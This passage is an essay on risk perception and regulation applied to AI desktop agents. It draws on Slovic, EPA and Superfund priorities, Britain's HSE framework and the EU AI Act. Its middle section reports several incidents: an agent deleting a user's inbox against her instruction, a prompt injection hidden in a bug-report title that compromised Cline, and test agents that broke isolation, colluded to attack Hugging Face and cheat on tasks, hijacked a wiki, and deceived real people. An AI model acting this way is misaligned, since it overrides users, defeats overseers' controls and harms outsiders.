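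Nobody has established the right exponent, and people don't always care more when there are more victims. In later work on "psychic numbing", Slovic described how people can feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. The formula also depends only on the number of victims, so an accident that harms nobody scores zero, and one of the most consequential accidents of the twentieth century would score close to zero.

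### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor's core melted. Nobody died, and Slovic wrote in his 1987 article that few if any later cancer deaths were likely.

Slovic thought no other accident in American history had been as costly to society as the one at Three Mile Island. It devastated the company that owned the plant. Stricter regulation made reactors more expensive to build and run, public opposition grew, and utilities relied more on expensive energy sources. Slovic suspected that the accident had also made people more hostile to other complex technologies, such as chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering.

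In "Perception of Risk" (1987), Paul Slovic contrasted accidents in familiar and unfamiliar systems. A train wreck may kill many people but cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because everyone understands roughly how trains fail. After a small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory, people may conclude that nobody fully understands the system and that the next accident could be a catastrophe.

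A strong reaction to a harmless accident can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose people are 90 per cent sure that a new technology will fail seriously only once in 1,000 years, but allow a 10 per cent chance that it will fail once in ten years. If it fails in its first year, they should become about 92 per cent sure that the worse estimate is right:

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 0.92

After the first failure, people expect a failure rate about eight times higher than before, even if that failure hurt nobody. By contrast, they learn almost nothing new about driving from one more car crash.

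Three Mile Island probably didn't cause all of the nuclear industry's troubles, since American utilities had been cancelling reactor orders for several years before it. The 1864 train collision at Sandsjö also fits Slovic's account poorly, because the line was new and Swedes still didn't turn against the railways. Sjöberg's point about the lack of alternatives explains that case better.

For agents, the theory predicts that a small incident will have large effects if people think it reveals a flaw that every copy shares and the developers don't understand. Users would abandon the product, companies would change it, and voters would want stricter rules. The reaction would also spread to agents from other companies. A more ordinary mistake, such as booking the wrong hotel, should have little effect even if it does more harm.

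### A deleted inbox and a bad update

An agent's deletion of Summer Yue's inbox looks like a good candidate for a signal event. Krebs on Security recounts that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer. The direct harm was limited to her email, but the incident suggested that even a safety expert's instruction to ask before acting might not restrain an agent.

The incident doesn't seem to have changed the product much. Three months later, OpenClaw's developers still described sandboxing as optional in their guide, and in August they released a version with more features and easier installation. We can't tell whether some users quietly left, because we don't have counts of active users from before and after the incident.

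Many OpenClaw users had probably accepted that it was dangerous before Yue's agent deleted anything. About two weeks earlier, Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, described its devoted following and experts' warnings about leaks and hijacking. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told her that more access makes such agents both more fun and more dangerous. People who already believed this would have learned little from the deleted inbox. Others could blame Yue for running the program on her real mailbox, which would give them less reason to worry about the technology.

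Professionals weren't all alarmed either. Goldman cites a survey by the software company Ivanti in which 77 per cent of 1,200 security professionals were at least somewhat comfortable letting autonomous AI systems act without human oversight. Another expert she interviewed still expected large companies to adopt OpenClaw much more slowly than hobbyists.

An attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, came closer to the shared failure in the example. Cline's developers used an AI model to sort bug reports. On 28 January 2026, an attacker submitted a report with an instruction for the model hidden in its title, then exploited other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official update. According to Krebs on Security, the attack installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of machines without their owners' consent.

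This incident should make people worry because it was involuntary and hard to notice, and it affected thousands of people through one flaw. But in March, Krebs on Security described AI assistants as still growing in popularity with developers and IT workers, the people most likely to have heard about the incident. Jamieson O'Reilly, the penetration tester who had found the exposed OpenClaw servers, thought the economic benefits made widespread adoption inevitable, regardless of the harm to security.

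People may have reacted so little because the attack was hard to explain and had no famous victim. People can't learn of a danger from an incident they never hear about or don't understand. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island was also technical, but people living nearby understood that they might have to leave their homes.

### Agents that escaped from tests

Three incidents with agents in testing or training caused much more alarm in 2026. None involved an agent on a private person's computer. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while working on a set of security problems. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the events of one week in July and found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had managed to communicate, and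 that about 700 of them had worked together on the attack. They were looking for a way to cheat on the problems.

In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing an agent's security skills when the agent invented several people and used them to try to get malicious code approved in a public software project. It also sent messages to real people who had no connection to the test, trying to persuade them to run harmful code.

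The last incident became public in September. OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks, making some edits under a name that looked like the administrator's. Techdirt reports that OpenAI seems to have known about the incident for months. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) notes that the company had not disclosed it before Reuters reported it. As with Cruise's robotaxi accident, the silence gave people a reason to distrust the company as well as the technology.

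The known direct harm was intrusions and deception, with no reported deaths or injuries, but the reaction was much larger. Researchers called for AI development to slow down, and Techdirt attributes their growing concern to these incidents. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown to let regulation catch up. The incidents were probably only part of the reason, since these leaders may also have been responding to how quickly their models were improving.

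This resembles the response to Three Mile Island, because experts reacted mainly to what the incidents implied about more capable systems. Learning that hundreds of isolated agents could cooperate changed their estimate of what might happen next. Cline's compromised update affected thousands of ordinary machines, but it relied on prompt injection, a weakness security researchers already knew about.

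### Whether public opinion changed

The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked Americans in March and September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In March, 55 per cent said it would do more harm, up 11 points since April 2025 (Bloomberg, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). In September, 53 per cent said so (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Most of the recent increase in pessimism therefore came before the Hugging Face attack, and pessimism did not increase further after it.

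Opinion about the speed of development also looks stable. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share at 63 per cent in February. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64 per cent in a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

These two figures are similar partly by coincidence. In Pew's survey, 16 per cent were not sure, while nearly everyone in the later poll chose one of the three speeds. Excluding the unsure raises Pew's figure to 75 per cent, so the two polls can't show whether or how opinion changed. Quinnipiac's comparison is better because the pollster and question stayed the same, but it concerns harm in daily life. Someone could be more worried about escaped agents in September than in March without expecting one to affect their own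 daily life.

An average can also hide differences between groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026. Among conservatives, it barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. These figures span three years of news about AI, so we can't attribute the rise to any particular incident. They suggest that people with different politics can draw different conclusions about AI's future from the same news.

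The evidence supports the signal-event theory better for experts and company leaders than for the public. Perhaps the public reacts strongly only to incidents that people can picture happening to them, such as a million people losing their savings overnight. Or most people may already have been so worried that news of escaped agents only confirmed what they thought.

### Fears about human survival

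In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, the most extreme form of catastrophic potential. This included 38 per cent who were very concerned. Twenty-five per cent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended in early June. In it, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or one voter in four overall, did not put AI among their top two.

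According to Jain's headline, this means people don't care. But they may instead see little that a politician could do about AI, or worry more about rent and medical bills because those are due this month. Whatever the reason, their answers about extinction would be a poor guide to how they vote.

People also seem more worried about the harm AI is already doing than about future catastrophes. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some about current problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about AI's benefits.

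In a study published in April 2025, Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe increased people's fear of one. But people who read them were still much more concerned about present problems, including biased decisions and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that warnings about the distant future don't distract people from current harms. The incidents with escaped agents happened after the study was published, and may have made a catastrophe seem less distant.

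A survey about technology in general produced a similar ranking. In March 2026, YouGov found that 84 per cent of Americans were concerned about misinformation, 83 per cent about personal privacy, and 41 per cent about some technology ending the human race.

These results are compatible with the psychometric claim about catastrophic potential, which is about differences between hazards, such as nuclear power and bicycles. Hoes and Gilardi compared different dangers of the same technology. People may still fear AI more than spreadsheets because only AI seems capable of a catastrophe. But for desktop agents, the results suggest that a story about leaked messages could worry people more than a warning about human extinction, because they can imagine a leak happening to them now.

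### Does dread of AI carry over to a desktop agent?

None of these polls covered agents that work on the respondent's own computer, so the evidence is indirect. Fear of AI doesn't stop people from using chatbots. Rutgers found that 72 per cent of American adults had used a major AI tool, and Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent were concerned about human survival. If both figures are right for the whole country, at least 45 per cent of adults belong to both groups, since 72 + 73 − 100 = 45.

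Pew Research Center (2026) reports that roughly one in four Americans use chatbots every day, although majorities think AI will put their personal information at risk. A chatbot that only writes text can do much less damage than an agent with access to a mailbox, so people who are comfortable with chatbots may not be comfortable with agents.

People's feelings about AI also depend on what it is doing. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. About half didn't want AI involved in such decisions at all. These decisions affect somebody else's life. An agent that sorts tenant applications for a landlord would be much closer to them than one that finds a receipt.

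Americans also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI agents acting alone. When a Quinnipiac poll made them choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous agents doing so. Prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into either answer, because a human attacker exploits an agent that somebody else runs. News coverage could influence which fear it raises. Techdirt objects to calling the escaped agents "rogue" because the word makes software sound like a person. A headline about a "rogue assistant" might frighten people more than one about a thief who tricked a program.

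The few experiments on related questions found only small effects. In a study by Pauketat and colleagues, participants saw slightly more harm in AI in general after reading about a single autonomous AI. The study tested the reverse of the question here, but it suggests that people don't automatically transfer their feelings between one system and the whole technology. Researchers could test the transfer directly by having some people read about the Hugging Face attack and others read unrelated news, then asking both groups about an agent that pays household bills.

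General dread may matter more for political tolerance, because voters and legislators often deal with AI as a whole. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it, and that most worry about models acting on their own to harm people.

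A person who happily lets Cowork sort their receipts could give any of these answers while thinking about far more powerful systems. If the resulting law covered every product built on the same models, it would also apply to the receipt-sorting agent, which hardly anyone had feared.

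## Do regulators judge risk as the public does?

Officials could plausibly judge desktop agents by expected harm or by how much the public dreads them. The experts in *Rating the Risks* treated risk as little more than expected deaths. If officials reason like those experts, they will start with common, dull problems, such as OpenClaw servers whose owners left the control page open to the internet. If they answer mainly to voters, they will start with whatever frightens people most, such as agents that escape from tests, even if few users ever encounter one.

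OpenClaw is only about a year old, so it is too early to tell which of them officials follow when they set rules and budgets. Older hazards have a much longer record, especially in American environmental regulation.

### The EPA checks its own priorities

In 1986 Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked about 75 of its managers and experts to compare 31 environmental problems. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other illness, damage to nature, and damage to things like buildings, and did not combine the four rankings. EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987) compared their results with Roper Organization opinion polls from 1984 to 1986. The table shows some of the problems.

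| Problem | Public concern (rank of 15) | EPA staff's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | High (1) | Medium to low |
| Chemical plant accidents | High (3) | Medium to low |
| Outdoor air pollution | High (4) | High to medium |
| Pesticides in food | Medium (7) | High to medium |
| Indoor air pollution | Low (10) | High for health |
| Chemicals in consumer products | Low (11) | High for health |
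| Global warming | Low (15) | High for nature and property, low for health |

The EPA's priorities and legal powers matched the public's ranking of risks better than the staff's. The GAO, Congress's audit office, later pointed out the same mismatch, with hazardous waste sites receiving far more federal money than indoor air pollution or pesticides.

This is good evidence that regulators don't simply follow expected harm. It is weaker evidence that they follow dread, partly because the staff estimated the risks that remained under existing controls. Some problems may have ranked low because the EPA was already working on them.

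The EPA also couldn't choose its priorities freely. The GAO traced part of the mismatch to the dozen or so environmental laws the agency had to carry out, each with its own standards. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, listed other obstacles, including poor data, bureaucratic habits, and political and public pressure. Public fear may therefore have reached the agency mostly through Congress, which wrote the laws. An EPA official who privately agreed with the experts would still have had to enforce those laws.

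People were worried about more than their own safety. In the Roper polls, 76 per cent called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem, but only 16 per cent thought toxic waste was close enough to their home to threaten their health. Terry Davies, a conservation expert writing in EPA Journal, quoted the view that Americans had come to see pollution as morally wrong as well as harmful. If that is right, morality, which some critics emphasise, can explain the public's ranking at least as well as dread can.

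New problems didn't always worry people either. Genetic engineering came 12th in the public's ranking and global warming came last. Frederick Allen, a member of the EPA task force, thought global warming worried people so little because it was distant, unfamiliar and had many causes. Data theft through an agent is similarly hard to see and to blame on anyone, so regulators who wait for public concern could be slow to act on it.

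### Cleaning up hazardous waste

Viscusi and Hamilton (1999), in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, studied decisions at 130 sites in Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up America's hazardous waste sites. The amount of risk that officials were willing to leave at a site depended largely on political factors and on biases in how they perceived risk, including anchoring (staying too close to a starting figure) and the availability heuristic (thinking an event is likely because examples come easily to mind). Officials also treated risks to imaginary future residents like risks to people who already lived there.

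Officials can share the public's errors in judging risk as well as respond to its demands. Politics also affected how much they spent to prevent each case of cancer, and its effect was greatest in the least efficient clean-ups.

Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste* summarises a related study by the same two economists. Cleaning up 150 sites would cost $2.2 billion and prevent 731 cases of cancer, or about $3 million a case. But at 101 of those sites, each case prevented would cost more than $100 million. Given the $2.2 billion total, those 101 sites can account for fewer than 22 of the 731 cases. The other 49 sites would prevent about 97 per cent of the cases.

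An official who wanted only to prevent cancer would have moved money from the 101 sites to almost anything else. But the EPA considered how much risk one person at a site would face rather than how many people would fall ill. This resembles Fischhoff's standard, under which a technology must be acceptable to every individual it affects. The rule is defensible when a family lives beside a dump but harder to justify where nobody lives, and only 14 of the 150 sites had residents.

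Distrust played a part too. In 1986 Congress ordered permanent clean-ups of waste, rather than containment, to stop the Reagan administration from favouring polluters. Legislators who distrust the makers of desktop agents, or the officials who supervise them, might also write detailed rules that leave regulators little room to judge each risk by its size.

### What agencies pay to save a life

If all regulators judged risk by expected harm, they would spend roughly the same amount to prevent a death whatever its cause, because otherwise they could save more people by moving money from expensive rules to cheap ones. Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) reported in *Risk Within Reason* that the cost per life saved ranged from $200,000 for fire protection in aircraft cabins to 660 times as much, $132 million, for a 1979 rule on DES, a synthetic hormone, in cattle feed.

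Different official values for a life explain only a little of this gap. *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988), a study for the federal advisory body ACUS, reports that EPA staff had used values from $400,000 to $7 million, less than an 18-fold difference.

The pattern looks more like dread, since the cheap rules tend to concern ordinary accidents and the expensive ones tend to concern chemicals that may cause cancer. In LSU's table *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*, safer steering columns save 1,300 lives a year at about $100,000 each in 1984 dollars. The Life You Can Save's *How Much Are We Willing to Spend to Save a Life* describes a list of 76 American rules by the economist John Morrall. The workplace safety agency's rules on electrical safety cost about $100,000 per life saved, while the same agency's limits on formaldehyde cost more than $1 billion.

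Zeckhauser and Viscusi also point to less psychological causes. The aviation agency had traditionally valued a passenger's life only by the earnings lost at death, which made safety measures look less worthwhile. The law required officials to set rules for food additives and air quality without considering cost. These practices would have produced some of these differences even if regulators had felt no dread.

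The best-known figures come from *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs and colleagues, 1995), which collected estimates for 587 measures. The median cost per year of life saved was $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins, about 58 times as much. In a second study, Tengs and John Graham calculated that moving the money to the most effective measures could save another 60,200 lives a year.

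Regulators had never adopted many of the measures in these studies. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, checked the 90 environmental measures in the second study and found that the EPA had put only 11 into effect. Nobody had even proposed the most expensive measure in the first study, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved. Nobody was spending money on these unadopted measures, so there was none to redirect to saving lives elsewhere.

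Tengs replied that experts she had interviewed thought companies might have adopted some of the controls voluntarily. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, thought companies were very unlikely to adopt such expensive controls voluntarily. She also objected that the calculation counted only lives saved and ignored other benefits, such as cleaner rivers.

She found that officials had often rejected the least cost-effective measures, frequently because the costs exceeded the benefits, as someone guided by expected harm would. By Tengs and Graham's own figures, less than 2 per cent of the possible gain would come from reallocating spending within the EPA, while more than half would come from medicine. The rules that officials did adopt still vary far more in cost than expected harm can justify, but the 60,200 lives are a poor measure of the deaths caused by public fear.

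### Britain's limits on tolerable risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, has included the public's concerns in its formal framework for deciding how far to control those risks. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which sets out the framework, drew directly on research on risk perception and named four things that matter to people about man-made hazards: how well they understand the process, how fairly the danger is distributed, how much control they have and whether they chose the risk.

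HSE sorts risks into three regions. It normally rules out an "unacceptable" risk whatever the benefits. A "broadly acceptable" risk is so small that it seldom requires further action. "Tolerable" risks fall between the two. Society lives with them to gain some benefit, believing that someone is controlling them properly. HSE insists that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable", and expects the people responsible to keep reducing these risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

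| Boundary | Yearly risk of death to one person |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable for workers | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable for both | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |

The limit for the public is ten times as strict as the limit for workers. Starr's 1,000-fold gap between voluntary and involuntary risks would put the public's limit at 1 in 1,000,000, a level of risk that HSE considers hardly worth regulating. The comparison is rough because workers don't choose their risks as freely as skiers do. But HSE seems to have accepted Starr's principle with a much smaller gap.

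HSE treats these limits as guidelines and lets what it calls societal concerns override them. Such concerns arise when a hazard could kill many people at once, threatens vulnerable people such as children, spreads its risks and benefits unevenly or is hard to judge intuitively. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1,510,000 in Great Britain each year, below the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm action against landlords who had skipped simple safety checks to save money, often putting young tenants at risk.

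The conduct of some landlords explains that decision better than dread of gas does. The average risk was small, but these landlords were imposing a larger one, for profit, on people who had little choice. The case supports both the view that regulators respond to the qualities of a risk and the critics' view that moral judgments matter.

HSE also expects that after a rare disaster, people will lose trust in the regulator and the government as well as in the company responsible, even if the precautions had been good. A signal event can therefore threaten officials directly, which gives them a reason to prevent it beyond its expected harm.

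The framework is still in use. HSE's web page for *Reducing risks, protecting people*, updated in July 2024, describes it as the approach its inspectors take, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation makes tolerability central to its own decisions. The framework's weak point is the difficulty of measuring societal concern. In *Gauging Societal Concerns*, Mansfield (2003) named choice, dread, mistrust and moral outrage among the things that affect what people will tolerate, then asked how anyone could measure that concern. Without a measure, an official can use "societal concern" to justify almost any decision.

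HSE's numerical limits concern deaths, so they don't cover a deleted inbox. The rule for tolerable risks would be easier to apply to agents, because it requires a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents. Suppose an undo function would cost an agent's maker $1 million a year and prevent losses of $600,000. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. If a regulator considered a cost grossly disproportionate only above three times the benefit, the limit would be $1.8 million and the maker would have to add the function. The multiple of three is invented, but any multiple above about 1.7 would also require the function.

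### Europe's criteria for high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on AI systems with "high-risk" uses, many of which are listed in Annex III. Article 7 lets the European Commission add uses to the list and sets out the criteria it must consider first. Many of these criteria resemble the psychometric scales, though they don't require ratings from 1 to 7.

| What the Commission must consider | Nearest psychometric quality |
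|---|---|
| How autonomously the system acts, and whether a person can override it | Control |
| Whether people can reasonably opt out of the outcome | Voluntariness |
| Whether it can affect many people | Catastrophic potential |
| How intense the harm could be | Severity |
| Whether harm would fall mostly on one group, or on people with less power or knowledge than the system's operator | Fairness, and knowledge among those exposed |
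| How easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome | None of the nine scales, though close to control |
| How large and how likely the benefits are | Perceived benefit |
| Whether the system has already caused harm or significant, documented concern | None, though a signal event could count here |

The Commission must also consider the system's purpose, how widely people use it, what data it processes and what protection other laws already give.

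The Commission can't add a use because people dread it or find it unfamiliar, only because it has features that may cause those reactions. This is a fairly sensible compromise between the two predictions, since officials consider most of the qualities associated with dread but have to look for them in the system rather than in opinion polls. The resemblance doesn't prove that psychometric research influenced the law, because a lawyer who had never heard of Slovic might also have thought of consent, power and reversibility.

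An agent that searches a mailbox would do badly on several criteria because it can act without approval and reads other people's personal data. The law also bars the Commission from treating damage to fundamental rights as easily reversible, and those rights include the protection of personal data. A leak of private messages would therefore probably not count as easily reversible, even if the agent's maker paid compensation.

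But the Commission would not reach those criteria for the iPad errand, because it can add only uses within the areas already in Annex III, such as education, employment and law enforcement, and a household errand is in none of them. The new use must also be at least as risky as those already on the list. Starr also favoured judging new risks against existing ones, but he used risks that people already accept rather than risks that the law already restricts.

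Suppose instead that a university used an agent to read students' emails and decide who gets an essay extension. This use falls within education. Students couldn't easily opt out, the university would have power over them, and one error could affect a whole year group. The same software could therefore be a candidate for the list when a university uses it but not when someone uses it at home.

This leaves a gap for bystanders, because the law defines a "deployer" as a person or body that uses an AI system, except for personal, non-professional activity. The criterion about an imbalance of power with the deployer therefore doesn't cover a relative who lets OpenClaw search the family's messages. Other laws may still protect the family. But under Article 7, the qualities that psychometric researchers would expect to trouble a bystander matter mainly when an organisation runs the agent.

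### Changes to the European rules in 2026

The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026, and its reasons don't fit either prediction neatly. Under the original timetable, every rule would have applied by August 2027. The rules for uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as machinery from August 2028. The opening of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected. Legislators who were simply following public fear would be unlikely to have given companies more time that year.

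The same regulation bans AI systems for making images of child sexual abuse or sexual images of people without their consent. The stated reasons include lasting psychological harm and large-scale abuse, but also human dignity and the values of the Union. A legislator could support this ban because of its expected benefits, in response to public outrage, or on moral principle.

A smaller change affects desktop agents. Some AI systems count as high-risk because they are safety components, meaning parts of a product that protect people or property. The amendment clarifies that software meant only for user assistance, automation or convenience is not a safety component. The stated reason, which reflects the expected-harm view, is that the old definition could extend the high-risk category further than the risks justify. An ordinary agent that sorts receipts would therefore fall outside this part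 of the law. But the exclusion depends on the maker's intended purpose, and an agent with access to the whole computer can do a great deal that its maker didn't intend.

### Should officials follow the public?

In his 1987 article, Slovic argued that lay people sometimes lack information about hazards, but that their idea of risk is richer than the experts' and reflects legitimate concerns that experts often omit. Someone who objects to a risk because others imposed it, or because it could kill thousands at once, hasn't miscalculated. Slovic wanted experts and the public to learn from each other. Thomas moved towards this when he acknowledged that the EPA's comparison had left out whether risks were voluntary, familiar or fair, and said the agency should keep such qualities in mind.

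Fischhoff adds that people care about how officials reach a decision as well as what they decide, and that they have every right to. An expert analysis that ignores the public's concerns may only make people angrier. By this reasoning, a regulator who dismissed worries about agents by citing a low number of incidents would lose trust without resolving those worries.

Zeckhauser and Viscusi reply that people also make real mistakes, and that these lead to deaths. Most people can't tell a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 100,000, although the second is 100 times as great. They overestimate rare dangers, especially after an accident, and underestimate common ones such as heart disease. Officials who respond to those errors regulate new technologies more strictly than old ones, and man-made carcinogens more strictly than natural ones, so the public pays more and is less safe.

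Officials also have their own reasons for caution. If they approve a harmful drug, everyone can see the victims, but if they delay a good one, nobody can identify the patients it would have saved. Similarly, if an official allowed an agent that later emptied people's bank accounts, the victims would be easy to identify, while the people who lost out because a useful agent was delayed would not.

Zeckhauser and Viscusi illustrate the problem with such caution by comparing two options. The first has a 10 per cent chance of exposing people to a risk of 1 in 100, and otherwise no risk, so its average risk is 1 in 1,000. The second would definitely expose them to a risk of 1 in 500. An official who compares only the worst cases will choose the second option, although its expected harm is twice as high.

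Their arithmetic is right, but the example leaves out the risk of many people being harmed at once, which the public may care about. If a million people face the first option together, there is a 10 per cent chance of about 10,000 victims. The second option almost certainly produces about 2,000. Someone who understands the averages may still choose the second option to avoid a catastrophe. Whether that is worth 1,000 extra victims on average is a value judgment that can't be settled by calculation.

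They have a stronger argument about learning. Suppose one treatment cures half of all patients, and a new one is equally likely to cure everyone or no one. The two treatments are equally good for a single patient. With two patients, a doctor should try the new treatment on the first and switch to the old one for the second if it fails. That cures 1.25 patients on average, compared with one if both get the old treatment. A regulator who bans every uncertain technology never finds out which ones are better than expected.

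This is a reason to let people try agents on tasks where a mistake is visible and easy to undo, but not to give every agent access to a bank account. The doctor in the example learns at once whether the first patient has recovered, while the owner of a stolen password may not find out for months, and bystanders never agreed to be in the trial.

Each side concedes something to the other. Slovic accepts that lay people sometimes lack information. Zeckhauser and Viscusi warn against overriding legitimate preferences in a democracy and admit that these are hard to distinguish from irrationality. They also accept that reassurance has value in itself, and that people may suffer more from thinking the government tolerates a risk than from the risk itself.

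Regulators could use both arguments by relying on measurement to estimate probabilities and on the public for judgments about consent, fairness and irreversible harm. For example, most people want agents to ask permission before high-stakes actions, so a legislator who followed public opinion might require a prompt every time. But in Anthropic's experiment, the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did, so a law that replaced the check with prompts would leave people less safe.

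That result would not justify ignoring the public's request for a prompt. People may want one because they think it catches mistakes, and the experiment shows that it often doesn't. But they may also think a message in their name should go out only with their agreement, and that view doesn't depend on how many mistakes the prompt catches. A regulator could require the automated check for dangerous commands and keep the prompt for messages and payments. Neither measure would give a say to the people whose messages the agent reads. They would need a different rule, such as a right to keep the agent from reading their messages.
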